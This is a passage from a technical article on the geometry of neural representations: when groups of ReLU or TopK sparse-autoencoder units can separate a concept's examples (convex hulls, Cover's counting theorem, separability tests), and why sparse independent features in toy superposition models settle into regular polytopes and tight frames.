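where conv stands for the convex hull and the bar adds a set's limit points. A half-space that contains $C$ also contains every weighted average of points in $C$, hence the whole hull. The other side of the boundary is convex too, so it contains the hull of $D$, and the hulls cannot meet. Conversely, if the hulls are disjoint, take the closest pair of points between them and place a hyperplane halfway, at right angles to the line that joins them.

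For a group of units the condition is weaker:

$$\operatorname{conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

The hull of $C$ must avoid the other data points, but not their hull. Each point of $D$ outside the hull of $C$ has a hyperplane that cuts it off, and different units can supply different hyperplanes. A finite number is enough, because each hyperplane also cuts off the points nearby. The condition is necessary because an intersection of half-spaces is convex, so any group active on all of $C$ is active on its whole hull. (The limit points matter only for infinite sets.)

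Both results assume that someone can choose the encoder weights freely, so they don't guarantee that training will find the units. They also apply to JumpReLU, whose regions are half-spaces too, but not to TopK.

### A disc inside a ring

Suppose the examples of concept A fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the examples of concept B lie on a ring of radius 3 around it. No single ReLU unit can separate A, because the hull of the ring contains the disc. Three units can. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, and give unit $k$ the pre-activation

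$$p_k = 1.2 - u_k \cdot x.$$

On the disc, $u_k \cdot x$ is at most 1, so all three units are active. Every point of the ring is within 60 degrees of some $u_k$, where $u_k \cdot x$ is at least $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, so at least one unit is inactive. Two units are not enough, because a half-plane containing the disc can exclude at most 141 degrees of the ring, which is less than half of it. A ring of radius 1.1 would require eight units.

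Each of the three units is also active on 63 per cent of the ring. An analyst looking at them one at a time would call them polysemantic, although together they identify A perfectly.

No number of ReLU units can separate the ring B from the disc A, where separation means that all the units are active at every point in B but at no point in A. The points $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ are in B, and their midpoint, the origin, is in A. A unit's pre-activation at the origin is the average of its pre-activations at those two points, so any unit active at both is also active at the origin.

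The code can still distinguish the ring from the disc if it has three more units, with pre-activations $u_k \cdot x - 1.2$. Each is active on 133 degrees of the ring and never on the disc, and every point of the ring activates at least one of them. B is then the union of three regions instead of an intersection, so an analyst who tests only intersections will miss it.

TopK can avoid the restriction, as Zhang and colleagues note, because competing units can outrank a unit between two places where it is active.

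### How closely a group of units can fit

The three units that separate A are all active on a triangle with an area of 7.5, while the disc has an area of 3.1. More than half of the triangle is therefore empty, and a new kind of input that landed there would activate all three units, just as an example of A does. This empty area counts as error when measuring how well the triangle approximates the disc, but not when testing whether the units separate A.

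More units give a tighter fit. A regular polygon drawn just around the disc exceeds its area by 65 per cent with three sides, 10 per cent with six, 2.3 per cent with twelve and 0.6 per cent with 24. Each doubling eventually cuts the excess to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues derive the general rate from older results on polytopes. If $K$ is a convex region with a smooth, curved boundary in $r$ dimensions, some group of at most $m$ units has an error of at most

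$$\nu(C \,\triangle\, K) + A_K\, m^{-2/(r-1)},$$

once $m$ is large enough. The first term is the weight of the points on which $C$ and $K$ differ, and the constant $A_K$ does not depend on $m$. Groups of ReLU units can make the error as small as one likes exactly when $C$ is convex, apart from differences to which $\nu$ gives no weight.

The exponent comes from the spacing of the flat faces. If $m$ faces are spread evenly around a ball, neighbouring faces differ in direction by an angle of about $m^{-1/(r-1)}$, and the corners stick out by an amount proportional to the square of that angle. Halving the second term therefore requires multiplying the number of units by $2^{(r-1)/2}$. This factor is 2 in three dimensions, 1,024 in 21 dimensions, and a 116-digit number in 768 dimensions, so a group of SAE units cannot trace a curved boundary in the full space. Flat-sided concepts need fewer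 units. A cube in $r$ dimensions, for example, needs only $2r$.

Zhang and colleagues checked the rate in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions with half-spaces placed by hand, and the error fell at least as fast as the formula predicts. With trained SAEs, the error fell quickly and then levelled off. For overlapping concepts in the plane, the best ReLU SAE stopped improving after three or four units, at an error of 0.0235, compared with 0.0142 for the hand-placed half-spaces.

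### The test for finite samples

Two finite sets have disjoint convex hulls exactly when some hyperplane strictly separates them. Training a linear classifier to separate $C$ from all other data therefore tests the one-unit condition without computing the hulls. If the classifier reaches zero training error, the hulls are disjoint. If a few errors remain, the hulls may still be disjoint, because training may have stopped too early. A linear program gives a definite answer by returning either a separating hyperplane or a point that lies in both hulls.

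Zhang and colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the separating hyperplane with the widest margin. They centred and rescaled each pair of concepts, set the penalty for errors to $10^4$, and refitted with a penalty 100 times larger until the number of errors stopped changing or they had done four fits. If no errors remained, they declared the convex hulls disjoint and reported the margin.

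For the condition on several units, one checks each point $v$ of $D$ separately. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, compute its distance to the hull of the examples $c_i$:

$$d(v, C) = \min_{a} \Big\| v - \sum_i a_i c_i \Big\|, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

The distance is zero if $v$ lies in the hull. They also describe a greedy algorithm that selects a subset of the examples whose hull comes within a chosen distance of every example, because the time needed to compute an exact description of the hull grows exponentially with dimension. The distances are enough to test separation without that description.

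All these tests are fragile, since one mislabelled example can stretch a hull across the whole cloud. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, propose a graded measure for a target set $A$ and a competing set $B$:

$$s(A, B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|} \min_{H \supseteq A} |B \cap H|,$$

where $H$ ranges over half-spaces that contain all of $A$. A value of 1 means that one half-space separates the sets. With equal numbers of examples on the disc and the ring, $s$ is 0.39 when the disc is the target, because every half-plane that contains the disc also contains at least 61 per cent of the ring. With the ring as the target it is 0. The measure tolerates stray points in $B$ but not in $A$, so an analyst should still remove doubtful examples of the concept first.

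We can test exactly whether a trained SAE's own units can separate a concept's examples from other data by taking every unit that is active on all the examples and intersecting the regions where those units are active. If other data remain in the intersection, no group of units that are all active on every example can exclude them, because the region of any such group contains the intersection. On real data few units are active on every example, and Zhang and colleagues require a unit to be active on only 70 per cent of them.

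They applied this looser version to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with the first letter of a word or word fragment as the concept. A linear classifier trained on the activation vectors predicted the letter with 0.958 accuracy. But the narrowest unit that covered the letter roughly matched it in only 5 per cent of the SAE-letter pairs. For the letter b, that unit was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

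### Results on image and text embeddings

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on eight clusters in the plane and on two real datasets. The first, Imagenette, contains photographs in ten classes, which the vision model DINOv3 converted into 768-dimensional vectors. The second contains sentences from Yelp reviews, which an OpenAI embedding model converted into 1,536-dimensional vectors, and its concepts are the reviews' star ratings. For each concept, they ranked the units by F1, intersected the regions of the top $N$ units, and recorded the $N$ with the highest score.

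| Concept | Encoder | F1 of best single unit | F1 of best group | Units in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer cluster in the plane | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Surrounded cluster in the plane | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster in the plane | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Tench (Imagenette) | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star sentences (Yelp) | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The surrounded cluster behaves as the theory predicts. The outer cluster is a reason for caution about inferring a concept's shape from the number of units it takes, because a single half-plane can separate this cluster, and a single unit did score 1 with another setting. A concept may take several units because its shape is difficult or because the SAE learned poorly placed boundaries.

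On Imagenette the evidence favours the second explanation. Tench was the easiest class for a linear SVM, with an error of about one in 100,000 on its training data, so even tench strictly fails the one-unit condition, but only by a handful of points. Across Imagenette a linear SVM reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best groups of units reached 0.897 for TopK and 0.752 for ReLU. The comparison is uneven because only the SVM had the labels, but the shape of the classes cannot explain most of the gap. The Yelp scores are harder to interpret because each sentence carries the rating of its whole review, so a neutral remark can appear under any number of stars.

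The best group contained more units when more units were active per input, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.82. In a very sparse SAE, each unit covers only part of a concept, so intersecting two of them loses examples. Units in a dense SAE are broad, so it takes many of them to exclude inputs outside the concept. Width mattered less than sparsity. Wider ReLU SAEs tended to need smaller groups, with an average correlation of −0.68 on Imagenette and −0.40 on Yelp, but the Yelp correlation varied so much between concepts that it is weak evidence. For TopK SAEs, width had almost no effect.

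For 13 of the 15 concepts in the two datasets, the best ReLU score came from a group of units, but for 12 of the 15, the best score overall came from a single TopK unit. The region where a TopK unit is active is partly bounded by the other units it competes with, so one TopK unit can fit a shape that would take several ReLU units. A good score from a single TopK unit therefore doesn't show that the concept has a simple shape.

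A high score for a group doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept either. With tench in the training data, one TopK unit scored 0.98. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only the other nine classes, the best group of units still scored 0.80 for tench.

### Small samples are almost always separable

In high dimension, disjoint hulls are often no achievement. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often they occur by chance. Take $N$ points in $n$ dimensions in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than $n$ of them. Of the $2^N$ ways to label the points with two classes, the number that some hyperplane separates is

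$$L(N, n) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, state the theorem for hyperplanes through the origin. Including a bias adds one dimension and therefore the last term of the sum. The argument counts regions in the same way as for an encoder, but with the roles of data points and weights reversed. Each data point defines a hyperplane in the space of possible weights and biases, and each region of that space corresponds to one labelling. For example, four points in a plane have 14 separable labellings out of 16.

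The share of separable labellings, $L(N,n)/2^N$, equals the probability that $N - 1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $n$ heads. It is 1 up to $N = n + 1$ and exactly one half at $N = 2(n+1)$, which is 1,538 for 768 dimensions.

Cover also asked whether the labelled points determine the class of a new point. The class is undetermined if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, since tilting the hyperplane slightly can then put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the average share of undetermined cases is $L(N, n-1)/L(N, n)$. The table gives both shares for 768 dimensions.

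| Points | Random labellings that are separable | New points whose class stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 769 | All | All |
| 1,400 | 99.99% | Almost all |
| 1,538 | 50% | 96% |
| 1,700 | Less than 0.01% | 82% |
| 3,076 | Practically none | 33% |
| 8,459 | Practically none | 10% |

About 2,000 points are thus enough to rule out chance for one balanced split in 768 dimensions. Locating a concept's boundary takes at least 8,000.

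Most labellings in Cover's count divide the points almost evenly, but a concept with 50 examples among 10,000 other inputs is a lopsided labelling, which is easier to separate by chance. One can correct for this by shuffling the labels, keeping the class sizes the same, and running the same test many times. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on linear classifiers for activation vectors, reports that SVMs reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. Without a shuffled comparison, a count like this is weak evidence about the concepts.

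Real data may also not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend the theorem to data made of low-dimensional pieces. At least half of all labellings of such data are guaranteed to be separable up to a sample size of twice the number of dimensions that the smallest piece spans, however large the surrounding space. They also show that a sample of rank $r$ never has more separable labellings than the same number of points in general position in $r$ dimensions. If the activation vectors lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the sample size at which half of all labellings are separable would be at most 102, again with one dimension added for the bias.

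In practice, a little noise gives the sample full rank. Wei and colleagues prove that stretching or compressing the space along any direction leaves their measure unchanged, so a hyperplane can separate the examples along a direction with almost no variance as easily as along any other. It therefore helps to project the vectors onto their leading principal components, chosen without the labels, before testing. In 50 dimensions, 561 points leave only 10 per cent of new points open to either classification. A linear projection maps convex hulls to convex hulls, so hulls that are disjoint after projection were disjoint before, but an overlap may be due to the projection itself.

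### Why hulls of samples are nearly empty

Cover's formula also explains why new points rarely fall inside the hull of a sample. If a cloud is symmetric about its centre, the centre lies outside the hull of $N$ sampled points exactly when all of them are on one side of some hyperplane through it. By symmetry, this is as likely as a random labelling being separable by a hyperplane through the centre. In 768 dimensions, even the centre has only a 50% chance of lying in the hull of 1,536 points, and it takes many more points to give the same chance to a point farther out. Data points from $D$ will therefore almost never fall inside the hull of $C$, which makes the condition for several units an even weaker test than the one for a single unit. Any test of this condition should limit the size of the group of units and score the group on new examples.

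In an early study, Jia and colleagues (2019) examined four networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and found that no activation vector lay inside the convex hull of another class, or inside the hull of the other vectors in its own class. They took this to mean that the networks learn something different from every input. But the result was the same for a network that classified only 46.6 per cent of its test images correctly, so high dimension alone is a better explanation.

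Balestriero and colleagues argued in 2021 that networks almost never interpolate, because in more than about 100 dimensions new inputs fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) that activations occupy fewer dimensions than there are neurons. He compressed 128-dimensional activation vectors with an autoencoder and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy. In that compressed space, most test points lay inside the training hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, since new inputs can lie outside the hull and still be close to the curved surface on which the data lie.

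However, the compressed hull is the wrong object for analyzing SAE units. The autoencoder is nonlinear and does not map hulls to hulls, so a ReLU unit may be able to easily exclude a point inside the compressed hull. Bonnasse-Gahot also found no clear relation between accuracy and the share of points inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training examples predicted errors better.

### Convexity scores

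*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) measures how often two kinds of path between examples of a class stay inside the class, without using hulls.

- The **Euclidean score** takes ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between two activation vectors, feeds them through the rest of the network, and counts how many the network assigns to the same class.
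- The **graph score** links every vector to its ten nearest neighbours, finds the shortest route between two vectors of a class, and counts the share of intermediate points that belong to the class. Two directly linked vectors score 1, and two with no route between them score 0.

With random labels and $c$ classes, the graph score is about $1/c$, so scores for different numbers of classes are not comparable. In the example of the ring and the disc, a densely sampled ring has a graph score of 1 because the shortest routes follow the ring. Its Euclidean score can be lower because about a fifth of the straight segments between its points cross the disc. A class made of two distant clumps can have a perfect Euclidean score and a low graph score. Only the Euclidean score is relevant to what ReLU units can separate, but it includes points where no data fall, so it is closer to a measure of approximation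 than of separation.

In networks for images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells, the graph and Euclidean scores were both well above the random level, and training on the class labels generally raised them. The correlation between the two scores was 0.57. Tětková and colleagues also report that classes with higher scores before this training were easier to recognise after it. They call this association strong, but the correlations were 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so each score accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how easily classes were recognised.

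Their classes are the network's predictions, not the true labels. This guarantees a perfect Euclidean score in the last layer, because the final linear classifier divides the space into convex regions. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) instead computes the graph score with true labels, which are better for studying how a human concept's examples are arranged among the activations.

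## Why independent sparse features form regular polytopes

Every test so far takes the positions of the activation vectors as given, but those positions depend on the directions that a network assigns to its features. These directions are hard to study in a language model because nobody has a list of its features, so Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had defined. When the features were independent, equally sparse and equally important, their directions pointed to the corners of triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular or nearly regular shapes.

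### The toy model

The input is a list of $m$ feature strengths $f_1, \dots, f_m$. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into an activation vector $x$ with only $n$ entries, where $n < m$, and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i w_i, \qquad \hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

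The same vector $w_i$ writes feature $i$ into $x$ and reads it back out, an arrangement known as tied weights. It removes any doubt about which direction represents a feature. Training adjusts the directions $w_i$ and the biases $b_i$ to minimise the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance, their arrangement depends on sparsity. If the features are always present, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important features form two antipodal pairs, each with two opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five features form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network represents only the two most important features at every sparsity.

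### Why sparsity makes sharing worthwhile

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. If the network stores only the first feature, it misses the second whenever that one is present, so the expected squared error is $p$. Alternatively, it can use $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. The outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are then correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both outputs are 0. This produces two errors with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error when $p < 1/2$.

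The exact threshold depends on what the network outputs for a dropped feature and on how important the features are. If the network outputs the constant $p$ for the feature it dropped, the error of dropping falls to $p(1-p)$, and sharing has the lower error only when $p < 1/3$. If the second feature has importance $I \leq 1$ and the network outputs zero for a dropped feature, dropping the second feature gives an error of $Ip$ and sharing gives $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing then has the lower error when $p < I/(1+I)$, so a less important feature must be rarer before it is worth storing. For $I = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.09.

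Overlapping directions can reduce error much more than perpendicular ones. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) replaces ReLU with an odd power such as $t^3$, removes the biases, and lets features have positive or negative strengths. It measures how far the error falls below that of a network that outputs only zeros. Perpendicular directions reduce the error by order $pn$ at best. Overlapping directions reduce it by order $pn^3$ when the function is cubic, there are more than $n^3$ features, and $p$ is below about $1/n^3$. With a linear output, overlap gives no such gain. Cubing shrinks small readings whatever their sign, so superposition needs some way to suppress small readings, but it doesn't have to be ReLU.

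### Why ReLU tolerates negative interference

ReLU does affect the shapes, because it removes negative readings but not positive ones. When features are very sparse, inputs with a single feature account for nearly all of the error. Elhage and colleagues write the loss on such inputs, with the feature at strength 1, as

$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2.$$

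The first sum is the error on the feature that is present. The second is interference, the false readings for absent features. If $w_i \cdot w_j$ is negative and the bias is zero, the false reading is negative and ReLU turns it into the correct answer, zero. If $w_i \cdot w_j$ is positive, the false reading passes through ReLU unless a negative bias cancels it. In a linear network the second sum contains $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ instead, so the sign of the inner product doesn't affect the error.

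Negative interference is harmless only when one feature is present. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading, as in the earlier example of three units in a plane.

In $n$ dimensions, at most $2n$ directions can avoid positive inner products with one another, and only $n$ mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs reach this limit. Any smaller set without positive inner products splits into mutually perpendicular groups, each with at most one more direction than it has dimensions. In three dimensions, the directions can form a tetrahedron (four directions), a triangle with an antipodal pair perpendicular to it (five), or three antipodal pairs (six). A seventh feature makes some positive interference unavoidable.

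### Feature dimensionality

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its feature dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of $w_i$, so the sum measures how much the other features overlap with feature $i$. $D_i$ is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all others and is set to 0 for a feature the network does not store. If every $w_j$ has length one, $D_i$ is one divided by the sum of the squared inner products of $w_i$ with all the vectors, including itself.

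| Arrangement | Dimensions | Inner products with the other directions | Sum of squares | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | −0.5 twice | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | −0.33 three times | 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 0.33 twice, 0.14 twice, −0.33 once, −0.80 twice | 1 + 1.67 = 2.67 | 3/8 |

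A square antiprism is a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees. In the three shapes with a dimensionality of at least 1/2, no two features have a positive inner product. The pentagon and the antiprism have more than two features per dimension, so some pairs of their features must have positive inner products.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. As sparsity rose, the average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and then, over a wide range, near 1/2, rather than falling smoothly. The limit of $2n$ directions helps explain the plateau near 1/2, because storing more features than antipodal pairs allow requires positive interference. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at the five values in the table and at zero.

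The dimensionalities also changed abruptly during training. In a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, the dimensionalities of some features jumped between values and the features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such small jumps. They warn that the shapes seem "too elegant to be true" and may be partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

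### The pentagon in detail

Take five directions of length one, 72 degrees apart. Each has an inner product of $\cos 72° = 0.309$ with its two neighbours and $\cos 144° = -0.809$ with the other two. A single feature at strength 1 therefore produces the readings

$$1, \quad 0.309, \quad 0.309, \quad -0.809, \quad -0.809.$$

ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves the two false readings of 0.309. A bias of −0.309 would bring these to zero, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.691. Lengthening the directions raises the correct reading again, along with the false ones. The best solution is a compromise between length and bias.

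Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculate this compromise for the limit of extreme sparsity, in which every input contains exactly one feature. The best pentagon has directions of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. A feature of strength $f$ then gives the following readings before the ReLU:

- $1.37f - 0.28$ for itself,
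- $0.42f - 0.28$ for each neighbour,
- a negative number for the other two.

The bias removes most of the positive interference, but not all of it. The neighbours' outputs stay at zero until $f$ exceeds two thirds, and reach only 0.14 when $f = 1$. The drawback is that the network also outputs zero for any feature weaker than 0.21, and outputs 1.09 for a feature of strength 1.

Their formula for the loss also shows how much the bias contributes. The table compares three ways to store five features in two dimensions.

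| Arrangement | Length | Bias of stored features | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antipodal pairs, fifth feature left out | 1 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Best pentagon without a bias | 0.92 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Best pentagon with a bias | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.016 |

In the first row, the network outputs a constant 0.1 for the missing feature. Without a bias, the pentagon is hardly better than leaving a feature out, but adding one reduces its error to less than a third of that size. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) that training has produced nearly equal, slightly negative biases in several versions of the toy model.

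The pentagon depends on sparsity because it fails badly when two non-neighbouring features are present at full strength. With these lengths and biases, the network then outputs only the feature between them, which is absent from the input.

### Other polygons, and where training stops

Chen and colleagues prove that, in two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss if length and bias have the right values. At a critical point the gradient is zero, so training can stall there even if a better solution exists. If there are more features than corners, the vectors for the remaining features are zero. Chen and colleagues conjecture that, beyond eight features, a regular polygon with one corner per feature is a critical point only when the number of features is a multiple of four.

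For six features, Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points, many of which have the same polygon but different biases. A pentagon with one feature left out has an error of 0.069, or 0.062 if the network outputs a suitable constant for the missing feature. A hexagon has a lower error of 0.048. But when they started training near a square, the network moved to a pentagon after a plateau in the loss and never reached a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues, whose inputs could contain several features at once, also say that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon.

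The amount of training data also affects which shape forms. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from a Bayesian posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data better. A pentagon leaves three more parameters free than a hexagon, so many more settings of the weights produce one. With few training examples, this outweighs the hexagon's better fit. In the samples, hexagons replaced pentagons as the most common shape at between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 600.

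A shape found in one trained network may therefore be an arrangement where training stalled rather than the best one for its features. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by training each two-dimensional network several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss.

### Charges on a sphere

The Thomson problem asks how equal electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that the toy model poses a similar problem. Suppose that all stored features have equal importance and directions of length one, and that the biases are zero. The first sum in the loss is then constant, and what remains is

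$$\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2.$$

Interference between features acts like a repulsive energy between points on a sphere. The solution of the Thomson problem for eight charges is a square antiprism, not a cube, and the toy model gives the same arrangement, which has less interference than a cube. Each corner of a cube has positive inner products of 0.33 with three other corners, and the squares of these add up to 0.33. For the antiprism, the squares of the positive inner products add up to only 0.26 per corner.

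Unlike charges, two directions stop repelling once they are 90 degrees apart. Any three directions in the plane that are at least 90 degrees apart have zero energy, so extreme sparsity alone does not favor the regular triangle over the others. Which arrangement is best then depends on inputs with two or more active features. With unit lengths and zero biases, the triangle has an average squared error of 0.125 on inputs with exactly two active features, while an antipodal pair with the third direction at right angles has 0.111. The triangle can be better only if inputs with all three features active also matter, or if other lengths and biases favor it.

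The Thomson solution for five charges is a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Mathematicians call a combination of shapes in perpendicular subspaces a tegum product. In the toy model, the three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the two in the pair each have 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5. Features in different factors do not interfere, which limits how many false readings can add up. This may be why networks with 30 dimensions contain small shapes of one, two and three dimensions instead of one large 30-dimensional polytope.

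### Tight frames

A set of vectors is a tight frame if $\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the vectors cover every direction of the space equally. For $m$ vectors of length one in $n$ dimensions, with $m \geq n$, the total squared overlap satisfies

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{m(m-n)}{n},$$

with equality exactly for tight frames. The proof uses the $n$ eigenvalues of $\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$. They add up to $m$, and their squares add up to the total squared overlap plus $m$. The sum of squares is smallest when all the eigenvalues equal $m/n$. For five directions in a plane the bound is 7.5, and the regular pentagon meets it.

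All five shapes in the table of dimensionalities are tight frames, so each of their features has $D_i = n/m$. The pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron are also equiangular, meaning all their inner products have the same absolute value. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that equiangular tight frames also minimise the largest overlap, and are the only sets of unit vectors that reach the Welch bound, $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81, above the bound of 0.61 for five directions in a plane.

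Tightness alone does not predict which shape forms, because it does not depend on the sign of the overlap. The cube and the square antiprism are both tight frames of eight vectors in three dimensions, yet only the antiprism appears in trained networks.

### Finding groups of features from the spectrum

With hundreds of features, one cannot recognise the shapes by eye. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, propose to find them from the eigenvalues of the frame operator

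$$F = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top.$$

The frame operator is an $n \times n$ matrix that stays the same when the features are renumbered. In one example, the features rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. The frame operator has the eigenvalue 1.5 twice, for the triangle's plane, and the eigenvalue 2 once, for the pair's line. Each eigenvalue equals the number of features per dimension in its group, so its reciprocal is the dimensionality of each feature in that group, which is 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair.

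An eigenspace is the set of all directions that belong to one eigenvalue. Let $P_\lambda$ be the projection onto the eigenspace of $\lambda$. The share of feature $i$ in that eigenspace is

$$p_{i,\lambda} = \frac{\|P_\lambda w_i\|^2}{\|w_i\|^2}.$$

For each feature the shares add up to one, and together with the eigenvalues they form what Ivanov and colleagues call its spectral measure. They also determine the dimensionality:

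$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_\lambda p_{i,\lambda}\, \lambda}.$$

The feature dimensionalities add up to at most $n$. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if they reach $n$, every feature lies in a single eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. To prove this, they compare $D_i$ with $w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$, where $F^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $F$. Over all features, $w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$ sums to the rank of $F$, and $D_i$ is never greater than $w_i^\top F^{+} w_i$. The two are equal only if all the eigenvalues that contribute to feature $i$ are the same.

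A set of 3,200 experiments tested whether trained networks reach this limit, using 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The dimensionalities summed to close to $n$ throughout, but fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over several eigenspaces.

A sum near $n$ is weaker evidence when features far outnumber dimensions, because random directions also come close to it. For 1,024 random unit directions, the sum would be about 99 per cent of $n$ in 16 dimensions but only 67 per cent in 512, so the evidence comes mainly from the wider networks. Similarly, if the 12,288 columns of an SAE dictionary pointed in random directions in a 768-dimensional space, their dimensionalities would add up to 94 per cent of the maximum, even though the columns would form no polytopes.

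The spectrum also fails to separate some groups of features. Three perpendicular antipodal pairs give the eigenvalue 2 three times, so all six features fall into one eigenspace, as would any other tight frame of six unit vectors in three dimensions. The frame operator is also insensitive to sign, because reversing a direction leaves $w_i w_i^\top$ unchanged. For example, directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have the same frame operator as a regular triangle, although two of their three inner products are positive. Ivanov and colleagues state that $d+1$ unit vectors that form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions must be the corners of a simplex, but some of the vectors may have to be reversed first. Identifying a shape therefore also requires the inner products within the group, which Ivanov and colleagues use to classify the other shapes. A simple first step, which Elhage and colleagues used in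 their plots, is to draw a graph that links each pair of features whose directions are not perpendicular. Each connected part of the graph is then one factor of the tegum product.

The theorem applies to any weight matrix that reaches the limit, but the toy model is the only case in which Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed that networks reach it.

### Unequal sparsity and importance

The regular shapes require features that are independent, equally sparse and equally important. Elhage and colleagues tested the need for equal sparsity by starting with a pentagon in which each feature was present on 5 per cent of inputs, then varying how often one feature occurred. The other four directions moved away from that feature as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the loss curves of two arrangements crossed, and the best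 solution switched abruptly from the pentagon to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out.

Differences in importance determine which features share dimensions. In a network with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. As sparsity increased, the less important features entered superposition first, while the most important ones each kept their own dimension until the features became very sparse.

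For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues mapped the outcome for every combination of sparsity and relative importance. The second feature was either not represented, represented in the opposite direction to the first (an antipodal pair), or the only feature represented, with sharp boundaries between these cases. Their theoretical map compares only these three solutions. Shi and colleagues point out a fourth, which Tom McGrath found by calculating the exact loss of the network without biases. In this solution, which can occur when both features are important and not very sparse, both weights are close to 0.71 and the network outputs the average of the two strengths for each feature.

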